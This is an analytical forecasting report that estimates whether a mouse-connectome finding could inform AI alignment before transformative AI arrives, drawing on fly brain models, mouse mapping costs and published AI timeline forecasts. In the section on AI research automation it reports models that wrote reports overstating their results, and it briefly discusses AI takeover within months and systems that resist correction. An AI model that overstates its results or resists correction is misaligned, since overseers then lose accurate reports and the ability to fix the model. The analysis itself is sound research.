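The original worm project also aimed to connect genes, wiring and behaviour, and Jain and Lichtman write that this "grand synthesis" has been elusive. But the worm may be an unusually discouraging example. Many of its neurons don't fire spikes, and it depends more than most animals on signals that travel outside synapses. Biologists also had no way to control its neurons with light until 2005, almost 20 years after the map was published.

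### A fly brain with one adjustable number

The fly map led to a useful model much sooner. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated 127,400 neurons from the FlyWire map and gave all of them the same simple behaviour:

1. A neuron at rest has a voltage of −52 millivolts.
2. When a neuron connected to it fires, the voltage rises if that neuron is excitatory and falls if it is inhibitory. The size of the change is proportional to the number of synapses between the two.
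3. Without further input, the voltage drifts back to its resting value.
4. If the voltage reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires and resets.

In symbols, the voltage v follows

T · dv/dt = g − (v − v_rest),

where T is 20 milliseconds and g is recent input, which fades over about 5 milliseconds. Each incoming spike changes g by w times the number of synapses. The only number the researchers adjusted was w, the effect of a single synapse. They set it so that activating the sugar-sensing neurons made a motor neuron for the proboscis (the fly's extendable mouthparts) fire at about 80 percent of its maximum rate.

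The researchers could check 164 of the model's predictions against real flies, and 91 percent were right. That figure slightly overstates the model's predictive ability, because most of the predictions came from one experiment in which "no" was usually the right answer. The experiment tested whether activating each of 106 cell types would make a fly extend its proboscis. Only 14 of them did, so predicting "no" every time would have been right 87 percent of the time. The model was right 95 percent of the time, and 10 of the 11 cell types it picked out produced the movement. On the predictions from outside this experiment, it was right 84 percent of the time.

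A control experiment gives a better reason to take the model seriously. Activating the sugar-sensing neurons drove the motor neuron in every simulation with the real wiring, but in only 1 of 100 simulations with randomly shuffled connection strengths.

The model also made predictions that would have been hard to make from the map alone. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antenna connect to the same cell in the grooming circuit, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. The model predicted that only the first group would activate the cell strongly, and recordings from flies confirmed it. In the simulation, three inhibitory neurons blocked the second group.

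The model got some inhibitory cell types wrong because its neurons are silent until something activates them, so inhibiting one that would normally be firing has no effect. It also missed the role of Usnea, a cell type flies need for normal feeding. When Shiu and colleagues disabled a gene that Usnea cells need to process neuropeptides, the flies behaved as though the cells had been silenced. The model leaves out neuropeptides, along with gap junctions, hunger and learning. Those gaps would probably make a similar model of a mouse's hypothalamus less accurate than the fly model was on feeding and grooming.

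Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, trained a network on a task to fill in properties missing from the wiring diagram. They built about 45,000 model neurons of 64 types, wired according to partial maps of the fly's visual system, and adjusted 734 numbers, such as how quickly each type of cell responds, until the network could detect motion in film clips. The trained network reproduced known features of real neurons, such as some cells responding only to movement in one direction. It worked much less well if the researchers altered the wiring or swapped excitation and inhibition.

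This method works when researchers already know what a circuit is for. Alignment researchers would have to guess what a social reward circuit is for, since that is what they want to learn from the map. They could train several versions of the model, each based on a different guess, and see which best matched recordings from living animals.

### A fly in a virtual body

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company whose head of engineering is Philip Shiu, released a video of a simulated fly walking to food, stopping to clean its antennae and then eating. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly in a simulated body* reported the company's initial claim. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) more carefully describes the fly as a combination of published parts.

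The brain is Shiu and colleagues' model, and the body is an existing simulation with 87 joints. Every 15 milliseconds, the software converts what the body touches or tastes into activity in sensory neurons and updates the brain. It then reads a few of the neurons that carry commands to the body, of which a real fly has more than 1,000. Eon Systems chose by hand how strongly each neuron the software reads affects the body. Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, move the legs. The simulated fly also has a visual system, based on Lappalainen and colleagues' model, but the company calls its activity somewhat "decorative" because it barely affects behaviour.

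Two weeks after the announcement, Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington made the same kind of fly body walk using a worm's connectome. They trained an artificial network to convert activity in the worm's motor neurons into movements of the fly's legs. In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Srinivas Turaga, a co-author of the visual model that Eon used, said that any random network might produce a walking fly if connected this way. Shiu partly agreed and said the fly was not a "full blown copy".

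The criticism is convincing about walking, because the trained controllers are mainly responsible for how Eon's fly walks. It applies less to eating, because the feeding circuit had already passed the shuffled-wiring test. Eon's fly therefore shows that researchers can connect a brain model to a body, but it adds little evidence that the brain model is accurate. Future demonstrations would be more persuasive if they included a version with shuffled wiring.

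### Models of mouse visual cortex

The best models of mouse cortex predict activity well but make little use of wiring. The MICrONS recordings of a mouse watching films cover 76,000 cells, according to the NIH BRAIN Initiative's *How a Cubic Millimeter of Brain Can Change Neuroscience*. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a neural network trained on recordings of this kind. It predicts each neuron's response from a film and the mouse's pupil position and running speed.

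Researchers trained the core of this network on 900 minutes of recordings from about 67,000 neurons in eight mice. For a new mouse, they kept the core and retrained only the parts that connect it to that animal's eyes and neurons. The network then predicted responses to new films better than a network trained on that mouse alone. Its artificial neurons also responded most strongly to the same edge orientations and positions in the visual field as the real ones. But a network can predict neurons' activity without containing the connections that produce it, so an engineer couldn't learn from this one how the circuit works.

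A 2020 model from the Allen Institute comes closer to an explanation. It has about 52,000 detailed neurons, surrounded by 179,000 simpler ones, with connections estimated from many experiments. It predicted several features of the wiring, and later experiments confirmed some of them. But another study found that the pattern of electrical currents in the model didn't match recordings. Researchers had to change the strengths of its connections and add feedback from other areas to improve the match.

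About ten years after MICrONS began, the director of the NIH BRAIN Initiative wrote that the answer to whether AI can benefit from learning how the brain learns was now closer to "yes", but still described better AI models as a likely future result. The benefit to AI has been slow to arrive for a programme designed with AI in mind, though MICrONS had to invent many of its methods.

### The limits of recording from a living brain

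If researchers could record every neuron in a living mouse, they could infer much of what the map leaves out. The largest recordings so far cover about a million neurons, or 1.4 percent of the brain's neurons, and take two readings a second. A neuron firing 50 times a second would fire 25 times between readings. The recorded neurons are all near the top of the cortex, because brain tissue scatters light, which limits microscopes to picking out single cells at depths of up to about 1 to 1.5 millimetres.

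Other methods are faster but cover far fewer cells. Researchers have recorded individual spikes from just over 300 neurons at once with voltage-sensitive proteins, and from up to a few thousand with fine electrode probes. Probes can reach deep regions, so they are the better choice for the hypothalamus. But Zanichelli and colleagues foresee no technology, except perhaps some very speculative ones, that could record all 70 million neurons at a useful speed. Mapping doesn't face the same limit, because microscopes can image dead tissue slowly, over years.

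One proposal is to learn the rule that connects structure to function in small animals. Researchers would record activity across the whole brain of a worm, fly or young zebrafish while activating selected neurons, then map the same brain with molecular labels. They could then train a model to predict each cell's behaviour from its shape, connections and molecules. If the predictions held up in animals not used in training, researchers could apply the model to a map of a mouse's brain and check its predictions against recordings from small parts of that brain.

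The wiring map would make the activation experiments much more practical. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* (2024) proposes using the map to choose which causal effects between neurons to measure. Only around 0.01 percent of the roughly 20 billion ordered pairs of neurons in a fly brain share a synapse, which leaves about two million pairs to test. This assumes that neurons without a synapse between them have little direct effect on each other, and the worm experiments cast some doubt on that.

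The zebrafish will provide the first good test of the approach in a vertebrate. Researchers have recorded more than 70,000 neurons in one larva for about two hours, and are mapping the same fish's wiring. One early result was discouraging, because training a model on two other fish first did not help it predict this one's activity. That model had no wiring data, so a connectome might improve it. If a model with wiring data still can't transfer what it learns from one zebrafish to another, the approach is unlikely to work on a mouse.

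### The computing power for a mouse

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse brain in real time would take about 0.1 petaFLOP/s (a hundred trillion calculations a second) and 1–2 terabytes of memory. One modern AI chip can calculate that fast, but in 2025 such chips held at most 288 gigabytes, so the model would need four to seven of them. Passing signals between chips could slow it down.

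These figures are for fairly simple neurons, with at most five compartments each, and leave out neuromodulators and the lasting changes in synapses that memory requires. If a faithful model needed a hundred times as much memory, it would take several hundred chips, which is still few compared with AI companies' clusters. Finding the right settings for the model might take far more computing than running it, and Zanichelli and colleagues do not estimate how much. For a mouse, though, the main obstacle is a lack of biological data.

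### Prediction as a form of understanding

Jain and Lichtman doubt that many brain circuits will have the kind of short explanation people usually expect, because evolution has filled brains with accidents and improvised fixes. They argue that AI makes another kind of understanding possible, and suggest three tests for it. A model of a circuit should be able to simulate the circuit's activity, predict what happens when someone silences a neuron or cuts a connection, and generate artificial connectomes that are hard to tell from real ones.

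If a predictive model is enough, L could be much shorter, since AI can fit one long before anyone can explain it. For an emulation, researchers mostly want predictions that stay accurate in new situations and over long periods. A predictive model is less satisfactory for the reward circuits, which Byrnes wants to turn into code that engineers can read and edit. A developer who used an unreadable model of such a circuit as a reward function would be adding a second neural network that nobody understands.

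A predictive model would still help researchers find the readable version. They could run thousands of simulated experiments, switching off one cell type at a time, and test only the most promising results in live animals. Shiu and colleagues used their fly model in much this way.

### Estimating the lag for a circuit

The fly maps show that first findings can come very quickly. Shiu and colleagues' model appeared in the same issue of *Nature* as the FlyWire map. On the same day, Seung (2024), in *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, used wiring to predict that six types of cell help flies see shapes. Garner, Kind and colleagues (2024), in *Connectomic reconstruction predicts visual features used for navigation*, made predictions about another part of the visual system. All of these researchers must have started before the map was published, so the lag between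 the map's publication and these first findings was zero or negative.

A mouse's reward circuits would take longer. Biologists had studied fly feeding and grooming for years, and already had flies in which they could activate one cell type at a time. Few such tools exist for the small clusters of the steering subsystem. A developer would also have to turn any discovery into something that can train an AI. The table gives a rough estimate for each step.

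| Step | Short | Middle | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a candidate circuit and model it | 0 years | 0.5 | 2 |
| Test it in living animals | 0.5 | 1.5 | 4 |
| Turn it into a reward function and experiment with it | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Use it in the design of a major AI system | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 1 year | 4 years | 10 years |

The long case includes time to wait for a map of a second animal or species. The short case assumes that researchers study the map before it is finished, have viruses ready to target the right cells, and have already tested hypothetical versions of the circuit in simulated agents. Most of that preparation could start now. The last step depends on developers as much as on science, and might never happen if no developer wants the result.

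### Estimating the lag for an emulation

A faithful emulation would take much longer. The worm still doesn't have one, 40 years after its connectome was published, and the best-known fly model was not presented as a copy of a fly. As of late 2025, nobody had simulated a fly brain with all its neurons firing at their natural background rates. A mouse emulation would also need rules for how its synapses change and an agreed test of success.

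| Purpose | Short | Middle | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read off a circuit's design and use it | 1 year | 4 years | 10 years |
| Build a faithful emulation of a mouse | 5 years | 15 years | 40 years |

Like the dates for M, these values are judgements and assume that people still direct the research. The chances are perhaps 10 percent that L is below the short value, 50 percent that it is below the middle one and 10 percent that it is above the long one. The five-year figure for an emulation requires the structure-to-function rule to work in fish and flies before the mouse map is finished, and then to carry over to mammals with little change.

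Neither range covers emulating a person. That would also require a human connectome, so it would probably come several decades after the first mouse map unless AI took over most of the work.

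## When transformative AI is expected

The remaining quantity is A, the date of transformative AI. Forecasts range from 2027 to the second half of the century, and some well-known forecasters changed their forecasts by a year or more in November 2026.

### Milestones and dates

The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, a small research group known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts two milestones. The first is a superhuman AI researcher, reached roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. Everyone in the group now thinks this will probably happen in 2027. The second is AI that beats top human experts at virtually all tasks, which they give a 35 to 65 percent chance of happening before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody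 deliberately slows AI development by much.

Several other people expect major milestones before 2030. The forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026). The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026 that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) within two to three years. By AGI he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. His co-founder Shane Legg puts the chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028 at about 65 percent, according to a November report on Digg. This means roughly an AI that can do the mental tasks a typical person can.

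Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, is a little more cautious, putting the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent. If development continues unchecked, however, he would be surprised to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028.

The Forecasting Research Institute's regular survey of AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) gives much later dates. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the occupation's economically useful tasks. The system must do this at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

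| Forecaster | Milestone | Date | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 | Trends and a model of AI progress |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 | The same |
| Legg | Minimal AGI | About 65% before 2028 | Personal judgement |
| Sentinel | Superhuman AI | About 2028 | A forecasting group's judgement |
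| Hassabis | Full range of human cognitive abilities | Late 2028 to late 2029 | Personal judgement |
| Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, superforecasters | AGI across non-physical occupations | Median 2047, if before 2100 | Survey, April–May 2026 |
| Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, experts | The same | Median 2050, if before 2100 | The same |

The panel's dates are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the median expert considers only 80 percent likely. Under that condition, the median expert gives a 25 percent chance of AGI by 2039, 50 percent by 2050 and 75 percent by 2065. Multiplying by 0.8 lowers these chances to about 20, 40 and 60 percent, which puts the overall median in the late 2050s rather than 2050.

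### How much the definitions explain

An AI could do AI research better than people without being able to audit a company or run a court case, so one can consistently expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and the panel's AGI much later. The panelists were also forecasting when most of them would agree that AGI exists. Commercial release, a low enough price and general agreement could all come some time after the capability.

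But differences in definition can't explain most of the gap. The AI Futures Project expects AI that beats top experts at virtually everything about two decades sooner than the panel expects AI to reach the lower standard of a 90th-percentile professional. Even if the requirements for price, release and agreement added five years, more than 15 years of the gap would remain.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about what happens after AI masters AI research. The AI Futures Project expects such an AI to learn everything else quickly. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that people with long timelines usually dispute this step. They expect progress to depend on things outside AI labs, such as collecting data in other fields.

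Transformative AI has to do most intellectual work, but it doesn't have to beat the top experts, and nobody has to agree that it exists. A should therefore come somewhat before the panel's AGI and probably after the first superhuman AI researcher.

### Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research

The November forecasts moved mainly because of an investigation by METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models. METR spent 11 weeks examining research at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR reviewed internal performance data, computing budgets and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, and found no obvious bottleneck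 that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's investigators found most informative (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

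Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling the researchers' speed. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gives a simple calculation:

1. Models improve through better algorithms and through more computing power for training. If each provides half of the progress, and training compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra allows for a range of two to three.
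2. Finding better algorithms takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery is proportional to √(labour × experimental compute).
3. Without extra experimental compute, labour therefore has to speed up by the square of two to three, or four to nine times.
4. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the requirement to perhaps ten times.

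In informal polls, Anthropic's staff reported a speed-up of about 12 times, which fits the calculation surprisingly well. Cotra concludes that if the trend simply continued, superintelligence would arrive within a year.

The AI Futures Project used the same evidence to forecast a superhuman AI researcher in several ways:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend recent growth in AI's "research taste", or skill at choosing what to try | July–September 2027 |
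| Extend the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI can do | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in speed-up per point on a capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only runs of the group's model that match METR's finding | February 2027 |

Most of the methods behind these dates rely on data from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the methods were independent. If the company's recent progress turns out to be a temporary burst, several of the methods will be wrong together. The speed-up also surprised the forecasters. The group interprets the finding as AI speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November, but in August even its most aggressive model gave that less than a 4 percent chance.

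### Reasons to expect a later date

Tadepalli's main objection is that Anthropic may also have increased its experimental compute. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but not faster growth in experimental compute. In one model Tadepalli uses, doubling experimental compute relative to its trend would speed up overall progress by a factor of 1.24 with no extra help from AI. A company whose researchers had become more productive would have good reason to give them more computing power.

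He also doubts the staff polls. If AI made each researcher seven times faster, Anthropic should be willing to lose 98 percent of its researchers rather than its best models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers about a similar trade-off, the median researcher said they would give up 40 percent of the team's headcount, or 30 percent of its computing power, to use the latest models instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a labour speed-up of about 1.3 times, enough to raise overall progress by only 10 to 12 percent. The estimate excludes any help GPT-5.2 already gave, so the full effect is probably larger, but it would have to be much larger to match the polls.

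Models also still struggle to produce important new ideas. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. Despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both wrote reports that overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they had already seen the method, so their scores are weak evidence of whether they could have invented it.

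This result is compatible with METR's, because AI can greatly speed up coding and experiments while people still choose most of the research directions. A superhuman AI researcher would have to choose them too. However, Epoch AI's test covers only one method, and companies have stronger models that they haven't released.

Faster coding doesn't always lead to more finished work either. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) links to a study in which coding agents produced more code but not more finished software, because people had to review it all.

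### How well forecasters have done

Over the past two years, AI has progressed faster than most forecasters expected. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with results and found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate of when AI would solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics was about 2054. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems.

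The Forecasting Research Institute's panel has made similar errors. In its spring survey, the median expert expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI would succeed 80 percent of the time at software tasks that take people 3.4 hours. A model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed in May. That should reduce our confidence in the panel's later dates, though forecasting a benchmark is different from forecasting when AI will outperform professionals in every office job. However, most forecasters were right that AI would have little effect on overall employment and GDP by now.

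The AI Futures Project has a mixed record of its own. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the pace in their scenario, and later raised this to 75 percent. According to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026), members of the group also moved their forecasts later during 2025, and two of them moved theirs earlier again in 2026. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had barely changed, but less than three months later they shortened them sharply. Another surprise could move the dates again, in either direction.

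### What could delay it

Suppose that transformative AI is R years away at the current pace, and something cuts the pace to a fraction f. The delay is

R × (1/f − 1).

Halving the pace would therefore turn two years into four, or ten years into twenty. A complete pause would add roughly its own length, or somewhat less if companies kept building data centres in the meantime.

A negotiated slowdown could cause the longest delay. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. The AI Futures Project wants an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, but no such agreement exists. Amodei opposes a general pause. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposes requiring a company to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. If three such models come before transformative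 AI, the waits would add six to nine months, or less if the company would have spent some of that time on testing anyway.

Pauses by single companies have been much shorter. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. It had announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning in August. Together, the two pauses probably delayed OpenAI by less than a month and didn't delay its competitors.

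Funding might also run short. AI shares fell sharply in the autumn, and AI Forecast Ledger cites a report that OpenAI's revenue was $20 billion below earlier projections. But Reuters reported in November that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026, so they can still borrow. A lasting funding shortage, or a lack of electricity for new data centres, would slow the growth of computing power. If that growth had been providing half of all progress and then stopped completely, the pace of progress would fall by at least half.

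| Source of delay | Status in December 2026 | Rough delay if transformative AI is otherwise two years away |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiated slowdown | Proposed, with no agreement | Two years if it halves the pace; longer for a long pause |
| Mandatory waits between models | Proposed, not law | Six to nine months for three models |
| Company pauses | OpenAI's two have ended | Less than a month so far |
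| Financing | Shares down, borrowing still high | Two years or more if computing power stops growing |
| Electricity and data centres | A possible limit on growth | A few months to two years |

The delays in the table are rough judgements, and they overlap. For example, a financial crash would make a slowdown easier to agree on, but the two delays wouldn't simply add up.

### What counts as "in time"

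The condition M + L < A treats the arrival of transformative AI as the deadline. The real deadline could be earlier, because developers design a system months or years before it becomes transformative. It could also be later, if people can still correct the first such systems. A more exact condition is

M + L < A − d + c,

where d is the time between settling a system's design and A, and c is the time after A during which developers can still retrain or replace the system. L ends when the design uses the finding, so d doesn't count the same time twice.

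The size of d depends on what the map provides. Developers could add a new reward function late in training, perhaps three to six months before a system is finished. They would need to use a brain-like architecture from the start, which might be a year or two before the system is finished.

The value of c is harder to guess. Mowshowitz lists several milestones that people confuse with one another, including a "point of no return" after which human decisions no longer affect the outcome. For a brain map, that point matters more than the first transformative system. If AI systems that do AI research improve their successors very quickly, the point of no return could come within months. Mowshowitz reports that Paul Christiano, who helped develop methods for training AI on human feedback, thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. If progress outside AI research is slow, as Tadepalli thinks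 possible, developers might have several years to make corrections. They would also need systems that don't resist correction, and the AI Futures Project thinks companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher.

If d is one year and c is zero, the deadline is one year before A. If d is six months and c is three years, it is two and a half years after A. Since d moves the deadline earlier and c moves it later, A itself is a reasonable central deadline.

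### Two distributions for A

The short distribution starts from the AI Futures Project's estimate of a 35 to 65 percent chance of AI that beats top experts before 2028. The probability of transformative AI by the end of 2028 is higher because the period is longer and the standard is lower. The chance of a slowdown and Tadepalli's objections reduce it to about 50 percent.

The long distribution starts from the panel's overall chances of about 20 percent by 2039 and 40 percent by 2050, but shifts them earlier for three reasons. The panel answered before the autumn's evidence, it has underestimated progress in the past, and the panel's question was about a milestone that includes price and general agreement.

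| Date of transformative AI | Short distribution | Long distribution |
|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2028 | 50% | 8% |
| 2029–2032 | 30% | 12% |
| 2033–2040 | 12% | 20% |
| 2041–2050 | 4% | 22% |
| After 2050, or never | 4% | 38% |

The median is the end of 2028 in the short distribution and about 2045 in the long one. The short distribution deserves more weight, because forecasters who expected fast progress have recently been closer to the truth. But its early dates depend heavily on evidence from one company, and a similar investigation at OpenAI or Google DeepMind could considerably strengthen or weaken the case for them.

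## The chance that the map comes first

A finding from a whole mouse connectome has about a 9 percent chance of reaching AI developers before transformative AI arrives on the short schedule, and about a 53 percent chance on the long schedule. Every input is an assumption. The dates for M are based on current projects and their costs, the values of L mostly on experience with fly maps, and the dates for A on published forecasts.

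### Combining the three estimates

The middle date for M is 2037, and the middle value of L for a reward circuit is four years. Adding them gives 2041, but that single date hides how uncertain both numbers are. A better method is to draw a smooth curve through the early, middle and late dates for M, draw another through the short, middle and long values of L, and add every possible M to every possible L in proportion to its probability. With roughly log-normal curves (lopsided bell curves with a long tail of late values), the chance that M + L is already past is:

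- almost zero at the end of 2028;
- 4 percent at the end of 2032;
- 42 percent at the end of 2040;
- 81 percent at the end of 2050.

The next step is to compare these chances with A, one period at a time. If transformative AI arrives in a given period, the finding comes first if M + L was past before the period began. If both fall in the same period, it comes first about half the time. The chance for the period is therefore

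(chance at the start + chance at the end) / 2.

For 2033–2040, the average is (4 + 42) / 2 = 23 percent. Under the short distribution, transformative AI has a 12 percent chance of arriving in those years, so the period adds 0.12 × 23, or 2.8 percentage points, to the total.

| Transformative AI arrives | Chance that the finding comes first | Short: chance of this period | Short: points added | Long: chance of this period | Long: points added |
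|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2028 | 0% | 50% | 0 | 8% | 0 |
| 2029–2032 | 2% | 30% | 0.6 | 12% | 0.2 |
| 2033–2040 | 23% | 12% | 2.8 | 20% | 4.6 |
| 2041–2050 | 61.5% | 4% | 2.5 | 22% | 13.5 |
| After 2050, or never | 90.5% | 4% | 3.6 | 38% | 34.4 |
| Total | | 100% | about 9% | 100% | about 53% |

The last row makes the long distribution look better than it is. It accounts for almost two-thirds of the 53 percent, and it includes futures in which transformative AI never arrives and nobody needs the map for alignment. If we count only futures in which transformative AI arrives by 2050, the probability that the finding comes first is 6 percent on the short distribution and 18 percent on the long one.

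With three-quarters of the weight on the short distribution, the overall chance that a finding from the map arrives before transformative AI is 20 percent. Nine of those 20 percentage points come from futures in which transformative AI arrives by 2050. In those futures, the chance is about one in ten.

The figure is so low mainly because the weighted chance of transformative AI by the end of 2032 is about 65 percent, and the map is very unlikely to come first in those years. Splitting ties evenly probably overstates the map's chance slightly, because within 2029–2032 the short distribution would put most of the AI arrivals near the beginning, while most of the chance for M + L is near the end. But that period adds less than one point in total, so the error is small.

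The calculation also treats A as independent of M and L, which is a bigger simplification, because AI should help to make the map if it improves quickly.

### How much AI could speed up the mapping

AI can speed up thinking much more easily than it can speed up chemistry. Suppose a project needs P years of physical work and T years of work that software could do, and AI does the second kind s times faster. If the stages run one after another, the project takes

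P + T / s

years. In the estimates that Payne adapted from Wellcome, P is five years of imaging and T is 9 to 17 years of segmentation and proofreading.

| Speed-up of segmentation and proofreading | Total time |
|---|---|
| None | 14–22 years |
| 2 times | 9.5–13.5 years |
| 10 times | 5.9–6.7 years |
| 100 times | 5.1–5.2 years |
| Unlimited | 5 years |

The first tenfold speed-up in thinking shortens the total by 8 to 15 years, and a second shortens it by only about one more. The total stays at five years or more however fast the thinking becomes.

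Much of the first saving has already happened. Google's recent results imply about 3,600 person-years of proofreading for a mouse brain, compared with Wellcome's 100,000. Asimov Press gives the proofreading rate with PATHFINDER as about 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue an hour. If that means an hour of a person's time, a whole mouse brain would take 7.4 million hours, or about 3,700 person-years, which is close to the figure implied by Google's results.

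General-purpose models may add to this. *ConnectomeBench* tested whether models from 2025 could pick which of two fragments continued a broken neuron. OpenAI's o4-mini, which had no special training for the task, was right about 80 percent of the time.

These gains won't move the middle date for M much further, because the estimate already includes them. With imaging ending in 2035 and two more years for correcting the long axons, perfect proofreading software would bring the map forward from 2037 to 2035 at best. Finishing before 2035 would require shortening the physical work or starting it earlier.

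The simplest way to shorten the physical work is to buy more microscopes. With 200 of the Princeton team's adapted microscopes instead of 40, imaging would take one year instead of five. At $500,000 each, the extra 160 microscopes would cost $80 million, which is not much in a project costing $1–2 billion. The project would also have to cut slices fast enough to keep all 200 microscopes running, and hire people to operate them.

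Faster microscopes would reduce the number of machines needed. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* considers combining tissue expanded by the LICONN method with a light-sheet microscope as fast as ExA-SPIM. It estimates that imaging a human brain this way would take 16,000 machine-years, which works out to about seven for a mouse brain. Such microscopes cost only $175,000 to $250,000, but nobody has built one that is both fast and sharp enough. AI might help design the optics.

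Robots could also load samples, change staining solutions and work through the night. But they can't make osmium soak into a brain much faster, and the chemical steps alone take at least several weeks. More importantly, a team may have to repeat those steps many times to get the procedure right, because it can't tell whether the procedure works until it has stained a brain. Max Schons, who led the *State of Brain Emulation* project, argues in Asimov Press that AI's gains are unlikely to multiply across a process with dozens of interdependent steps, many of which rely on skills that people learn over years in the lab.

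AI also can't do much to speed up fundraising. The middle date for M allows two years for winning a large award and building the microscopes, and another two for the final proofreading.

### If transformative AI finishes the map

Very capable AI would probably finish the map itself, but the finding might come too late to affect that AI's own design.

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates how quickly a superintelligent AI that arrived tomorrow could emulate a person. Working out how neurons behave and change would take 3 to 12 months, because each batch of laboratory-grown neurons needs 1 to 3 months to mature. Testing the method on mice would take 2 to 4 months, and scanning and reconstructing a human brain would take another 2 to 4. The total is about six months if everything works the first time, but more realistically over a year.

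A reward circuit from a mouse would require fewer steps. With enough microscopes, the scan might take weeks, but if the microscopes didn't exist yet, somebody would have to build them. Researchers would still have to test the circuit in living animals and then try it in an AI, which takes about a year in the short estimate for L. A reasonable guess is therefore that the finding would be ready one to two years after A.

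Whether that is too late depends on how long people can still correct the first transformative systems. If AI could take over within 6 to 12 months, as Paul Christiano reportedly thinks, the finding would come too late. If developers had three years, the finding could still shape the successors to those systems, which might matter more than the first ones. The reply is right that AI would probably finish the map, but the map would help with safety only if people had a long time to make corrections.

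Developers would also be trusting an AI whose goals they weren't sure of to explain where good goals come from. They could check some of its work by comparing traced neurons with the original images and by silencing the proposed circuit in mice. But the mouse experiments are slow, and developers racing each other might skip them. If developers already had good reason to trust the AI, they would need the map less.

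One way to prepare for this situation is to do the slow physical work first. AI that arrives in 2032 could redo all the segmentation and proofreading within weeks, but it couldn't make up the time lost by not starting the microscopes in 2028. If a mouse brain had already been stained, labelled and fully imaged, most of the five years of physical work would be done. Imaging makes up only $200–300 million of Wellcome's estimate, so a project that stopped after imaging would cost far less than a finished connectome.

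An early map would be useful only if it recorded the right molecular information, and nobody knows yet what information an emulation would require. The risk of recording the wrong things is smaller for reward circuits, where researchers at least know to label neuropeptides and their receptors.

### Changing one assumption at a time

The table below repeats the main calculation with different inputs. The last column uses the three-to-one weighting and counts only futures with transformative AI by 2050, so it is the best guide to whether the map would help with alignment.

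| What changes | M + L past by the end of 2032 / 2040 / 2050 | Short | Long | Weighted, AI by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 / 42 / 81% | 9% | 53% | 9% |
| Funding arrives soon and cuts the time to the map by 30 percent | 9 / 60 / 92% | 12% | 61% | 12% |
| The map takes 50 percent longer | 1 / 23 / 61% | 6% | 42% | 5% |
| The lag is one year | 13 / 63 / 89% | 13% | 61% | 13% |
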